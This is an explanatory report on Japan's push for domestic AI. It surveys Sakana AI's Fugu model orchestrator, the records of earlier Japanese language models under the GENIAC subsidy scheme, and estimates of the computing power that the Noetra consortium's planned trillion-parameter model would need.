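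The other version, Fugu-Ultra, is slower and writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction, a worker to carry it out and a list of the earlier answers that worker may read. The lists also restrict what workers see of one another's actions. Without that restriction, later workers tended to follow the first one's path and added little. Sakana AI trained Fugu-Ultra by trial and error, with a reward of 0 for a plan the software could not read, 0.5 for a readable plan that led to a wrong answer and 1 for a correct answer.

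Some of the results that Sakana AI reported in June, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra | Best of the three workers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Bench Pro (software engineering) | 59.0 | 73.7 | 69.2 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.2 | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 47.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
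| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 86.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Fugu-Ultra beat the best single worker on seven of the report's eleven benchmarks, tied on one and lost on three. Where possible, Sakana AI used scores reported by the workers' developers, so the test conditions may have differed. In a separate trial of automated AI research, Fugu-Ultra's average lead over the next model was smaller than the variation among its own three runs. Combining models clearly helped with programming, but the gains elsewhere were mostly small.

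Early users were less impressed. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collected their first reactions. The AI researcher Ethan Mollick found Fugu-Ultra "incredibly slow", and his usual coding tests took 30 minutes. Reports on cost conflict. One user built a simple game for $7.32 with Fugu and $37.85 with Claude Opus 4.8, but liked the Fugu version less. Asia Times cites an assessment that Fugu can cost up to five times as much as Opus. These reports all date from June, and Sakana AI says it updates its pool of models and retrains Fugu as new models appear.

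For Japan, the more important claim is political. Sakana AI's launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, presents the service as a realistic blueprint for AI sovereignty. It cites recent export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as proof that access can disappear overnight. If one provider withdraws, Fugu sends the work to the others.

That protects customers against trouble with one company, but it would not help much against a decision by the US government, because all three named workers are American and one rule could remove them all. Fugu could still choose workers and write plans, but the quality of its answers would depend on the models that remained. At launch, Sakana AI was still planning to add open models and its own. The Decoder concluded that such a system may make users more resilient but "it's not the same as true sovereignty".

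Manufacturers would also lose control of any request sent to a closed foreign model. Customers can exclude particular worker models from the standard version of Fugu, but a company that excluded every foreign one in June would have had few left. The benchmarks don't test robot control, so Fugu is still unproven at Noetra's main job.

Ha does not present Fugu as a substitute for a Japanese model. At the symposium he named three pillars of Japanese AI sovereignty: pretraining, adapting models to Japanese values, and combining them with the world's best models. If Noetra's model is strong, Fugu would have a model it could use that no foreign government could withdraw, which may be one reason Sakana AI has a stake in both approaches.

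### The disputed questions

Supporters and critics disagree mainly about the following:

- Have Japanese developers trained language models good enough to justify a much larger one?
- Can Noetra get enough computing power for a trillion parameters, and get it in time?
- Is the public money sufficient, and will the government stop paying if the project fails?
- Does a very large general model make robots better at physical work?
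- Does Japan have factory data that its competitors lack, and does that data improve a model?
- Can 44 owners, some of them rivals, share their data and agree on one model?
- How much independence would Japan gain from a model that it trains on American chips?

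## What earlier Japanese language models achieved

Japanese developers have trained language models with 100 billion or more parameters from scratch, and in 2024 one of these models beat leading American ones on a Japanese test. But no Japanese developer appears to have finished a trillion-parameter model. The team that came closest, led by the man who now directs Noetra's model development, tested the training methods for one in 2024 and then went back to much smaller models.

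### Training from scratch and continued training

Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The average error that pretraining reduces, called the loss, is:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

N is the number of tokens in the training text, x_t is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to x_t based on the tokens before it. A token assigned a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one assigned 10% adds 2.30.

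A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random parameters, but the model's design may still come from abroad. Preferred Networks based the architecture (the arrangement of layers) of its first two PLaMo models on Llama, an open-weight model family from the American company Meta. It did not use Llama's trained weights.

In *continued training*, the developer minimises the same loss but starts from weights that someone else has trained. The Tokyo company ABEJA (2024) described doing this with Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Mixtral's original tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, split Japanese into many small pieces, so ABEJA first added Japanese entries to its vocabulary. This reduced the token count of ABEJA's collection of Japanese web pages from about 400 billion to about 260 billion, which let the model read and write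 Japanese in about a third fewer steps.

ABEJA then trained the model on those pages, on another 30 billion tokens of Japanese it had collected itself, and on about 126 billion tokens of English and program code. Developers usually mix in English and code because a model trained only on Japanese for a long time tends to lose earlier skills. Instruction training follows, as it would for a model trained from scratch.

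The second route takes much less computation. ABEJA used about 416 billion tokens, while Preferred Networks used about 2 trillion for PLaMo-100B, its 100-billion-parameter model. Mixtral is also a *mixture-of-experts model*, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 13 billion in Mixtral's case. Multiplying the parameters in use by the number of tokens gives a rough estimate that PLaMo-100B took nearly 40 times as much computation as ABEJA's training.

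The developer still depends on foreign releases and cannot control their timing. While ABEJA was working on its model, Mistral released the larger Mixtral 8x22B and Meta released Llama 3.

Japanese models trained from scratch can still depend on foreign datasets and models. Preferred Elements, the Preferred Networks subsidiary that built PLaMo-100B, had to revise its targets for the model's image training after the German non-profit LAION stopped distributing its image dataset (Preferred Elements, 2024). For speech, the company connected PLaMo-100B to Whisper, an open speech-recognition model from OpenAI.

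Some teams enlarge a finished model instead of training a large one from the start. *日本語での対話・作文性能に力点を置いた大規模言語モデルの開発* (西澤, 畠山, 森 and colleagues, 2025) describes Tanuki, a 7.5-billion-parameter model that a team led by the University of Tokyo trained from scratch. The team then "upcycled" it into a larger mixture-of-experts model. In upcycling, a developer copies parts of each layer several times to create the experts, adds a small selector that sends each token to a few of them, and continues training so that the copies diverge. The larger Tanuki has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are used for any token. The total is less than eight times 7.5 billion because the eight experts share the rest of each layer.

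The Tokyo company ELYZA enlarged a foreign model using "depth up-scaling", which means adding layers to a trained model, usually copies of some of its existing layers, and then training the deeper model further. Noetra could use either method to reach a trillion parameters in steps, although it has not said it will.

### How GENIAC paid for computing power

GENIAC, the METI and NEDO scheme, supported most of these models. In a presentation on the fiscal 2023 supplementary budget, 杉之尾, a METI official, put the allocation for computing subsidies and data trials at 29 billion yen. GENIAC has since run further rounds, so this is not its total cost. Noetra's first-year funding of 387.3 billion yen is more than 13 times the 29 billion yen allocation.

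The government awarded the money through competitions, and each winner received funding for about six months of computing. METI's Yuta Akimoto describes the terms in *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* (2025). In the first cycle, from February to August 2024, small companies and start-ups received a flat grant, and large companies received half of their costs. The money paid for time on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. By the third cycle, small companies received two-thirds of their costs and could use any provider, and the subsidy also covered data preparation.

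The first three cycles supported 53 projects. In June 2026, METI announced 16 more for a fourth cycle (*Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models*, 2026). This brings the total to 69 projects, though there are fewer developers because several were selected more than once.

The detailed rules shaped what developers could attempt. Under the METI rules from 2024, the ceiling on subsidised costs was normally the market price of a GPU node plus 10%, multiplied by the number of nodes. (GPUs are the chips that developers use to train AI models, and a node is a server that holds several of them.) If a developer's own contract covered more computing power than the subsidised part, officials also calculated that part's share of the real contract price and applied the result if it was lower:

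Y = X × (m × t) / (M × T)

X is the contract price, M and T are the number of nodes and the period in the contract, and m and t are the number of nodes and the period that count for the subsidy. If a company paid 600 million yen for 40 nodes over 12 months and the project covered 20 of them for six months, Y would be a quarter of the price, or 150 million yen.

Developers also had to use the same number of nodes throughout and pay for the whole period, even when the chips were idle. This suited one long training run much better than a series of small experiments followed by a large run.

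In the fourth cycle, METI now requires applicants to find their own computing provider and does not let them rent from public research institutes or universities. The subsidy can now also pay for computers for giving outsiders free trials of a model, and METI counts such trials in an application's favor.

The OECD policy database's entry *GENIAC* (2026) lists the scheme's aim as reducing Japan's dependence on foreign AI infrastructure. The first cycle reduced that dependence only for models, because its funding for computing went to two American cloud companies.

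### The trillion-parameter test

One of the ten projects in the first cycle closely resembled Noetra's plan. In February 2024, Preferred Networks announced that its subsidiary would build a multimodal model with 100 billion parameters and "test pre-training" of a language model with a trillion (*PFE to Develop 100B Multimodal Foundation Model*, 2024).

Preferred Elements finished the main pretraining of the 100-billion-parameter model by mid-May, roughly on schedule. It reported 540 trillion calculations per second on each GPU, against a target of 400 trillion. Maintenance and faults at Google's data centre had repeatedly interrupted the work, and a saved copy of the model was corrupted over the May holidays.

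Shuji Suzuki, who led the pretraining, said in GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025) that his team had time to train the model only once during the project. He found the preparation hardest, especially collecting and cleaning enough good Japanese text. Only about 35% of the training tokens were Japanese, and the rest were English or code.

Preferred Elements planned to spend only about a month on the trillion-parameter part of the project, from mid-July to 15 August 2024. It aimed to choose a mixture-of-experts method, implement and optimise it, and check its performance. By May the team had compared several ways of training mixture-of-experts models and was developing software to spread a trillion parameters across many machines.

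The project does not seem to have produced a trillion-parameter model. NEDO's summary of the results, *100B/1Tパラメータからなる大規模マルチモーダル基盤モデルの構築*, gives test results only for the 100-billion-parameter model and lists only that model's weights for release. For the larger model, it lists know-how about training. Daisuke Okanohara, then chief executive of Preferred Elements, similarly said that the project had established "a technological foundation" for models of 100 billion and a trillion parameters, according to GENIAC's *Event Report* (2024).

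NEDO had asked only for a test, so this was not a failure, but it's weak evidence that the same people can train a trillion-parameter model to completion. A month of testing can show that the software runs and that the loss falls at the start, but it can miss problems that appear only after months of training, such as sudden instability or a poor mix of data. Okanohara will face those problems at Noetra, with far more money and several years instead of a month.

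In the second cycle, Preferred Networks first planned a mixture-of-experts model of up to 30 billion parameters. According to NEDO, the targets were to beat PLaMo-100B on three Japanese tests and, in programming, to beat a 70-billion-parameter Swallow model, a Japanese adaptation of Llama 3. Suzuki's team met its benchmark targets earlier than expected with an ordinary model of 8 billion parameters, so it agreed with NEDO to drop the mixture-of-experts design.

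The improvement came largely from the training data. The team used its own models, including PLaMo-100B, to help create about 100 billion tokens of high-quality Japanese and English text, roughly 50 times the size of the Japanese Wikipedia. It then trained the small model on that text, aiming to cut computing costs and electricity use to less than a tenth of the larger model's.

This is the best Japanese evidence for Tamba's "teacher" argument. A large domestic model helped produce training data, and a much smaller student model then matched or beat the large one. However, the teacher had 100 billion parameters, a tenth the size planned for Noetra's model. The result doesn't show how much more a trillion-parameter teacher would add, or whether a foreign open-weight teacher would have done as well.

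The PLaMo models changed size and hardware several times:

| Model | Pretraining | Parameters | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo-13B | August–September 2023 | 13 billion | ABCI 2.0, AIST's supercomputer |
| PLaMo-100B | February–May 2024 | 100 billion | Google Cloud |
| PLaMo 2 (open versions) | October 2024–April 2025 | 1 and 8 billion | Preferred Networks' own cluster |
| PLaMo 3 (open versions) | Fiscal 2025 | 2, 8 and 31 billion | ABCI 3.0 |

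Preferred Networks developed the last group with the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research institute. According to NICT's *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築*, Preferred Networks built the test version of its commercial model, PLaMo 3.0 Prime, on these models and released it in March 2026. The full version followed on 22 June. If that version uses the same base, it probably has no more than 31 billion parameters, about 3% of Noetra's reported target.

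### The other large models

Between April 2025 and March 2026, NICT trained a considerably larger model of its own from scratch, with 208 billion parameters, on 12 terabytes of Japanese text. The text came partly from NICT's collection of Japanese web pages, which it has since expanded to 70 billion pages, and partly from synthetic data supplied by Preferred Networks. NICT wanted a model faithful to Japanese culture and identity. The project shows that a Japanese team can complete a training run of this size, but NICT's summary includes no test scores to show how good the model is.

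In GENIAC's first cycle, the National Institute of Informatics (NII), which leads the public LLM-jp project, planned to train a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. According to NEDO, it would have 175 billion parameters and be trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, about half of them Japanese. At the final presentations in September 2024, NII's director-general, Sadao Kurohashi, said that pretraining of the model, which by then had 172 billion parameters, would continue after the six months of subsidised computing time ended. NII later finished the model and includes it in its published LLM-jp-3 series.

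The National Institute of Informatics (NII) promised to publish its failures along with its results, which makes LLM-jp useful even to developers who don't use its models. NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 MoE Series* reports a mixture-of-experts model that has 9.2 billion parameters, uses 2.9 billion of them at a time, and performs about as well as a 7.2-billion-parameter model. This matters for Noetra because a trillion-parameter model would be very expensive to run if it used every parameter for every token.

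Stockmark, a Tokyo company that sells AI search to businesses, trained a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch in the first cycle. It wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, and aimed for 90% correct answers on business questions where ChatGPT had scored 40%. At the presentations, its technical head, Kosuke Arima, said the model suppressed hallucinations significantly, but GENIAC's account includes no figure.

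SoftBank says its largest Sarashina model has about 460 billion parameters, more than any of these. The company uses it as a teacher model for Sarashina mini, a commercial model with 70 billion parameters. The larger model appears to be the biggest that a Japanese developer has trained without using foreign weights, but it is less than half the size Noetra is aiming for.

NEC and NTT have focused on models that are cheap for companies to run. NEC introduced a 13-billion-parameter language model in 2023 and sells its successors under the name cotomi. NTT released tsuzumi 2, which has 30 billion parameters and can run on a single GPU, in October 2025.

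The online retailer Rakuten presented Rakuten AI 3.0, a model with about 700 billion parameters, as Japan's largest. According to press reports, however, Rakuten built it on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its size is consistent with those reports, since DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. If the reports are right, Rakuten has shown that a Japanese company can adapt a very large model, but not that it can pretrain one.

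The Swallow models are the best-known Japanese adaptations of foreign models. Researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST make them by continuing to train open-weight models, mainly Llama. The Swallow Project has also published its own training datasets of code and mathematics. It has trained its models on 32 cloud servers with Nvidia H100 chips, a modest number for work on large models.

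When a model is too large for one GPU, each GPU stores only part of it and has to fetch the next layer's parameters from the others, which can leave it waiting. Swallow's engineers had to solve this problem, and Noetra will face it on a larger scale. Swallow's software fetches the parameters while the GPU is still calculating the current layer, which reduces the wait. This makes the program more complicated but does not change the training result.

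Some GENIAC projects were closer to physical AI. In the first cycle, the self-driving company Turing built Heron, a 73-billion-parameter model that handles images and language. In the second cycle, it planned a model with more than 30 billion parameters that would also handle driving actions and predict how nearby vehicles and people will move. Toyota's subsidiary Woven by Toyota won support for a model of about 7 billion parameters that interprets video from city streets. These projects gave Japanese engineers some experience with Noetra's main task, but with models less than a tenth the size of the one Noetra plans.

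### How the models scored against foreign ones

The most widely cited evidence for Japanese skill comes from Jaster, a collection of Japanese tests with short answers. GENIAC used six categories: logical inference between sentences, question answering, reading comprehension, multiple choice, mathematical reasoning and basic language analysis. A perfect score is 1. The model sees four worked examples before each question in the "4-shot" version and none in the "0-shot" version.

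Preferred Elements published these 4-shot scores in May 2024, before PLaMo-100B was finished:

| Model | How the developer made it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI's own pretraining | 0.77 |
| PLaMo-100B (provisional) | From scratch in Japan | 0.71 |
| Swallow 70B | Llama 2 with continued training in Japanese | 0.68 |
| StableBeluga2 70B | Llama 2 with further instruction training | 0.67 |

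According to NEDO, PLaMo-100B had overtaken GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on both versions by the end of the project. This was an achievement for a team that had entered the field only the year before. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models available in mid-2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic had much more computing power.

The May scores are weaker evidence for training from scratch. Swallow 70B came within 0.03 of PLaMo-100B, although Meta had done most of Swallow's pretraining. StableBeluga2, which had no special training in Japanese, was another 0.01 behind. PLaMo-100B later improved, but ELYZA also reported beating GPT-4 in the same GENIAC cycle, with models built on Llama. On this evidence, both approaches reached roughly the same level in Japanese in 2024, and building on an existing model cost far less.

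Jaster also measures little of what Noetra needs, since a model can do well on short questions about Japanese text and still be poor at planning a long job or writing control software. Some of PLaMo-100B's lead may come from the large share of Japanese text in its training data rather than from a general advantage. In November 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as its leading model, METI's Akimoto still gave the victory over GPT-4o as the example of what GENIAC had achieved in large language models.

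Later results mostly show Japanese teams getting more from small models. At a Google event in Tokyo in 2025, Preferred Networks reported that PLaMo 2.0 Prime had more than ten times the "capability density" of its predecessor. This measure divides the size a standard model would need for the same performance by the model's actual size. Sakana AI's Namazu Small, which is adapted from an Nvidia model, outscored a much larger Nvidia model in the company's own tests.

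Both results suggest that Japanese developers are good at data preparation and the later stages of training, but neither shows that they can produce a very large model better than the best open-weight one.

### Who uses the models

Japanese models have scored well on tests but are not yet the usual choice. In March 2026, after three GENIAC cycles, Japan still relied on foreign base models, a problem NEDO cited in its case for the new programme. NEDO had a reason to stress the problem, but in doing so it also admitted that its earlier scheme had not solved it.

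At the first cycle's final presentations, Ken Otani of Microsoft Japan observed that many GENIAC developers had shifted from general models to specialised ones. Later winners included models for drug discovery, customer support, anime and food retail. A company with a few months of subsidised computing may find it easier to sell a good model for one industry than to compete with OpenAI.

Preferred Networks has tried to win customers on price and licensing. Asia Times reported that PLaMo 3.0 Prime costs less than half as much as comparable models from OpenAI and other foreign competitors. The company also offers an 8-billion-parameter translation model free to individuals and to businesses with annual sales below 1 billion yen. It had planned to make PLaMo-100B free for research and to charge for commercial licences.

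Some public bodies want a model they can run privately. In October 2026, the city of Ibaraki, near Osaka, and the telecommunications company NTT West began testing a Japanese-made language model for staff at some of the city's primary and middle schools. According to クラウド Watch's *茨木市とNTT西日本、国産プライベートLLMを活用した小中学校向け校務AIの実証を開始* (2026), the trial runs until the end of March 2027 and is the first of its kind in Japan. The trial shows that some customers care where a model comes from. If it is the first, such use in schools was still at a very early stage in late 2026.

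The larger user numbers in GENIAC's project plans are for existing services. Stockmark had sold its information service to 300 large companies, and the customer-support company Karakuri counted about 10 million users a year. Both planned to add their new models to these services, which could bring domestic models to many people quickly. But that doesn't show that customers asked for domestic models or preferred them to foreign ones.

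### Noetra's people and its first model

Noetra has brought together teams that used to work separately. The staff on loan to it include engineers from the companies behind Sarashina, cotomi and PLaMo, and from the institute that helped make Swallow. The joint release from Honda and the other founders doesn't break these loans down by team, although Preferred Networks has named its PLaMo team.

Noetra starts from a stronger position than any single GENIAC project did. Its engineers have trained models of 100 billion parameters and more, worked with mixtures of experts and dealt with hardware failures during training runs. They have a weaker record of scaling models from several hundred billion parameters to a trillion, and of winning customers from foreign suppliers.

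Noetra's first model will be a "reasoning foundation model" for text. The founders want it to understand Japanese well, reason logically and follow instructions, and they plan to build it in phases from fiscal 2026, which ends on 31 March 2027. It will be the base for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The corresponding first task in NEDO's basic plan is to develop general abilities that many applications need.

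According to a Taiwanese report, 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026), Noetra will publish its first model within fiscal 2026. But the founders' announcement commits them only to starting development in fiscal 2026, with releases in stages depending on progress. Noetra appears not to have released any model by early December 2026, nor has it announced a size or test score for the first one.

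## What a trillion parameters takes in computing power

The figure of about one trillion parameters comes from one newspaper, Nikkei. The Decoder, DIGITIMES and SiliconANGLE relayed its April report, so they don't confirm the figure independently. In July, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Noetra's planned computing centre would support training "trillion-parameter-scale AI models" as it expands. That describes the centre's planned capacity, and Noetra may decide to build a smaller model.

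The programme's official documents do not specify model size. NEDO's basic plan sets goals by function instead. The models should be able to reason across text, images, video and sound by March 2029 and about physical space by March 2031. The plan leaves the required test scores open because multimodal models have no established benchmark yet, and it has outside experts review the targets every year. NEDO's summary of the winning proposal lists a series of models but does not give their sizes.

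METI's April evaluation plan for the NEDO programme is a little more specific. The first model should match the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies commonly use. METI also wants the weights of at least one model every fiscal year from 2026 to 2030, and it counts energy efficiency as part of a model's performance. Noetra could probably meet these targets with far fewer than a trillion parameters, at least in the early years.

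If Noetra builds a trillion-parameter model, the computing power it needs will depend mostly on how many of those parameters the model uses at a time.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

A large language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen, each with two main parts. The attention part lets a token draw on information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately and usually holds most of the layer's parameters. In a *dense* model, every token is processed with all of the parameters.

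To build a mixture-of-experts model, the developer replaces the feed-forward network in most layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and adds a router. For each token, the router gives every expert a score and picks the few with the highest scores. Only those experts process the token, and the layer adds up their results:

y = Σ g_i × E_i(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i is the weight the router gives that expert. The sum covers only the experts chosen for this token, and the router may choose others for the next one. An expert rarely corresponds to a human subject such as law or welding, because the experts' specialisms emerge during training.

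The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model, in July 2025. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has 1.04 trillion parameters. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 384 experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. One more expert processes every token. The model therefore uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, or 3% of the total. It needs roughly as much calculation per token as Preferred Networks' largest open PLaMo 3 model, which has only 31 billion parameters in total.

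The total number of parameters still determines how much memory the model needs. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which hold the parameter itself, its latest correction and some running averages. For a trillion parameters, that is about 16 terabytes. Each of the Nvidia Rubin chips planned for Noetra's centre has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Training would therefore need at least 56 chips just to hold these numbers. At one byte per parameter, the finished model would take up about one terabyte, which is too much for the computer on board a typical robot.

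Mixture-of-experts models also create a lot of traffic between chips. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens must travel to them and back in layer after layer, and a slow network leaves chips idle. Nvidia therefore links the 72 Rubin chips in a rack so closely that they behave as a single accelerator. Tom's Hardware reports Nvidia's claim that Rubin racks can train mixture-of-experts models with a quarter as many chips as its previous generation, Blackwell. Most of that gain may come from the chips' own speed, since Rubin is rated at 3.5 times Blackwell's speed for training with 4-bit numbers.

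### The training arithmetic

A simple rule gives the approximate number of operations needed for pretraining:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of *active* parameters, those used for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Predicting a token takes two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, so the total is six. The rule ignores some of the attention computation, which grows with the length of the text but is usually a small share of the total.

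For D, 20 trillion tokens is a reasonable assumption. Moonshot AI used 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that a dense model makes the best use of computing power at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 20 trillion tokens for a trillion parameters. The results for two possible designs are very different:

- Dense, with all one trillion parameters active: 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations
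- Mixture-of-experts, with 40 billion active: 6 × 4 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^13 = 4.8 × 10^24 operations

The dense model takes 25 times as much calculation, although both would appear in a headline as "one trillion parameters".

By the same rule, training Preferred Networks' PLaMo-100B, a dense model, on about 2 trillion tokens in 2024 took about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. A trillion-parameter model would need four times as many if it were a mixture of experts, and 100 times as many if it were dense. The mixture-of-experts model would be a moderate step up in computation for Noetra's engineers, though balancing hundreds of experts would be a new difficulty at that size.

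### Training time on the planned centre

A chip calculates faster with numbers stored in fewer bits, but these numbers are less exact, and rounding errors can make training unstable. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* reports that Nvidia rates one Rubin chip at 4 petaflops (4 thousand trillion operations per second) with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 petaflops with 8-bit numbers and 35 petaflops for training with 4-bit numbers.

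In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. A large training run often achieves 30 to 40% of the rated speed, a share that engineers call *utilisation*. The training time is then:

time = C / (number of chips × rated speed × utilisation)

With 27,500 chips and 16-bit numbers, the rated speed of the whole centre is 1.1 × 10^20 operations per second. At 30 to 40% utilisation, pretraining would take this long:

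| Number format | Mixture-of-experts, 40 billion active | Dense, one trillion active |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30–40 hours | 32–42 days |
| 8-bit | 7–9 hours | 7–10 days |

The surprisingly short times for the mixture-of-experts model are too optimistic. DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model show one reason. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, and used 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining. Each chip therefore averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, which was 35% of its 16-bit rating but only 17% of its 8-bit rating. At 17% of the 8-bit rating, the 8-bit run on Noetra's centre would take about 16 hours.

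A harder limit is that training happens in sequence, so adding chips eventually stops speeding it up. The model processes a batch of tokens, and the program must update the parameters before the next batch can begin. Moonshot AI used batches of 67 million tokens. At that size, 20 trillion tokens require about 300,000 updates. To finish in 30 hours, the centre would have to complete nearly three updates every second, each requiring a forward and backward pass through all the layers and a large exchange of data between chips.

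A developer would more likely use a small part of the centre for longer. Ten of the roughly 382 planned racks, with 720 Rubin chips in total, would finish training the mixture-of-experts model in about 55 days at 35% of their 16-bit speed. Nvidia's wording about trillion-parameter training "as the AI factory expands" is therefore a little puzzling, because a model like Kimi K2 could be trained on the first few racks. Nvidia may have had a denser model or much more data in mind, or it may have wanted to leave room to sell more chips.

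### Computers available before 2028

Until its own centre opens, Noetra will rely on other Japanese providers' computers. Honda and the other founders did not name the providers in their joint release. NEDO's selection criteria included the plan for computing resources and whether the team had enough experience of setting up and using large numbers of GPUs. Noetra must therefore have given the reviewers a plan, but it is not public. The first contract runs only to the end of March 2028, so Noetra has to complete all the work under it on other companies' machines.

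Likely candidates include AIST's supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, which has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. SoftBank, which has promised infrastructure to Noetra, announced in July 2025 that it had installed more than 4,000 Blackwell chips.

Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company, is another possibility, although it is not among Noetra's 42 named shareholders. NVIDIA said in 2024 that Sakura planned to expand from 2,000 to nearly 4,000 Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, and eventually to offer about 10,800 GPUs. Sakura has since installed a Blackwell cluster that ranked 63rd on the June 2026 TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers. The cluster's core count fits 140 servers with eight chips each, or 1,120 chips.

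Using Nvidia's 16-bit ratings of about 1 petaflop for a Hopper chip (including the H200) and 2.25 for a Blackwell chip, and 30 to 40% utilisation again, the same two models would take:

| Computer | Chips | Mixture-of-experts | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank's Blackwell system | about 4,000 | 15–21 days | 1.1–1.4 years |
| ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 | 23–31 days | 1.6–2.1 years |
| Sakura's Hopper chips | about 4,000 | 35–47 days | 2.4–3.2 years |
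| Sakura's Blackwell cluster | about 1,120 | 55–74 days | 3.8–5.0 years |

These times assume that Noetra has each machine to itself, which is unlikely. ABCI 3.0 serves many research groups, and SoftBank has its own models to train. But even with a quarter of ABCI 3.0, Noetra could pretrain the mixture-of-experts model in three to four months.

Japan therefore already has enough computing power to pretrain a trillion-parameter model like Kimi K2, and Noetra could in principle pretrain one long before its own centre opens. But a dense model of that size would occupy one of the country's largest AI computers for more than a year, which few developers would accept for a single attempt.

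KDDI, whose research arm is a Noetra shareholder, may be able to add capacity. DC Post MEA's *HPE And KDDI To Open Osaka Sakai Data Center By Early 2026* (2025) reported that KDDI and the American computer maker HPE would install a Blackwell rack system at a new data centre, for start-ups and other companies developing AI. The plan was for one such system, which on its own would suit experiments better than the main training run.

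### What else uses computing power

If a trillion-parameter model needs only a few per cent of the planned centre, Noetra needs other reasons to buy 27,500 chips. There are several, including that the final pretraining run is often a small part of what a developer spends on computing.

Much of the rest of the computing power goes to trial runs. Before a long run, engineers train many smaller models to compare data mixtures, numbers of experts and training settings. Some trials fail, and a fault late in a large run can force the team to repeat weeks of work. The research group Epoch AI, in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), estimated that the final training runs of released models used a minority of OpenAI's research computing that year. Preferred Networks' team, by contrast, had time to train PLaMo-100B only once under GENIAC. With more computing power, Noetra could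 train again after a mistake.

*Reinforcement learning* comes after pretraining. The model tries to solve problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at each of a million problems and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, or 1.28 trillion tokens in total. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes another six. With 40 billion active parameters, the total is about 4 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of what pretraining takes.

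The share of time is probably larger, because a model writes one token after another and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. Noetra's model is also supposed to learn about the physical world, so some of its attempts may have to run in a simulator, which needs additional computing power.

Video could add much more. If the model converts each frame into 256 tokens, one hour of video at two frames per second becomes 1.8 million tokens, and ten million hours become about 18 trillion, nearly as many as in the text run above. At 30 frames per second, which might be useful for learning quick movements, about 670,000 hours would produce the same number. Developers can compress video more heavily, but they risk losing the small details of contact and motion that matter to a robot.

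The programme also calls for the model to produce synthetic data for other developers. Generating 10 trillion tokens with 40 billion active parameters would take 8 × 10^23 operations, a sixth of the number needed for pretraining. A dense trillion-parameter model would need 2 × 10^25 for the same output, over four times the mixture-of-experts model's entire pretraining. This is a strong argument against a dense design for a model meant mainly to teach smaller ones.

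Running for a full year at 35% of its 16-bit speed, the centre could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 operations, enough for the mixture-of-experts pretraining 250 times or the dense version ten times. The centre is therefore much too large for one model of Kimi K2's type but a reasonable size for a laboratory that releases a new model every year, trains on large amounts of video and runs many experiments. This estimate doesn't show whether Noetra has enough engineers and data to use the centre fully.

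### The planned centre

Besides the Rubin chips, Nvidia's announcement lists 13,750 of its Vera processors, which handle general computing tasks, and 140 megawatts of data centre capacity. It doesn't give the number of racks, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* calculates 382, based on 72 Rubin chips per rack. That many full racks would hold 27,504 chips, which doesn't quite match the announced number, so Nvidia probably rounded its figures.

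Nobody has officially named the site. The best guess is Sakai, a city next to Osaka, where SoftBank is converting a former Sharp LCD factory into a data centre. In April, The Decoder, citing Nikkei, reported that Noetra would process some of its data there. After the launch, 台灣產經新聞網 wrote that the Rubin chips would go to Sakai, but it cited no source.

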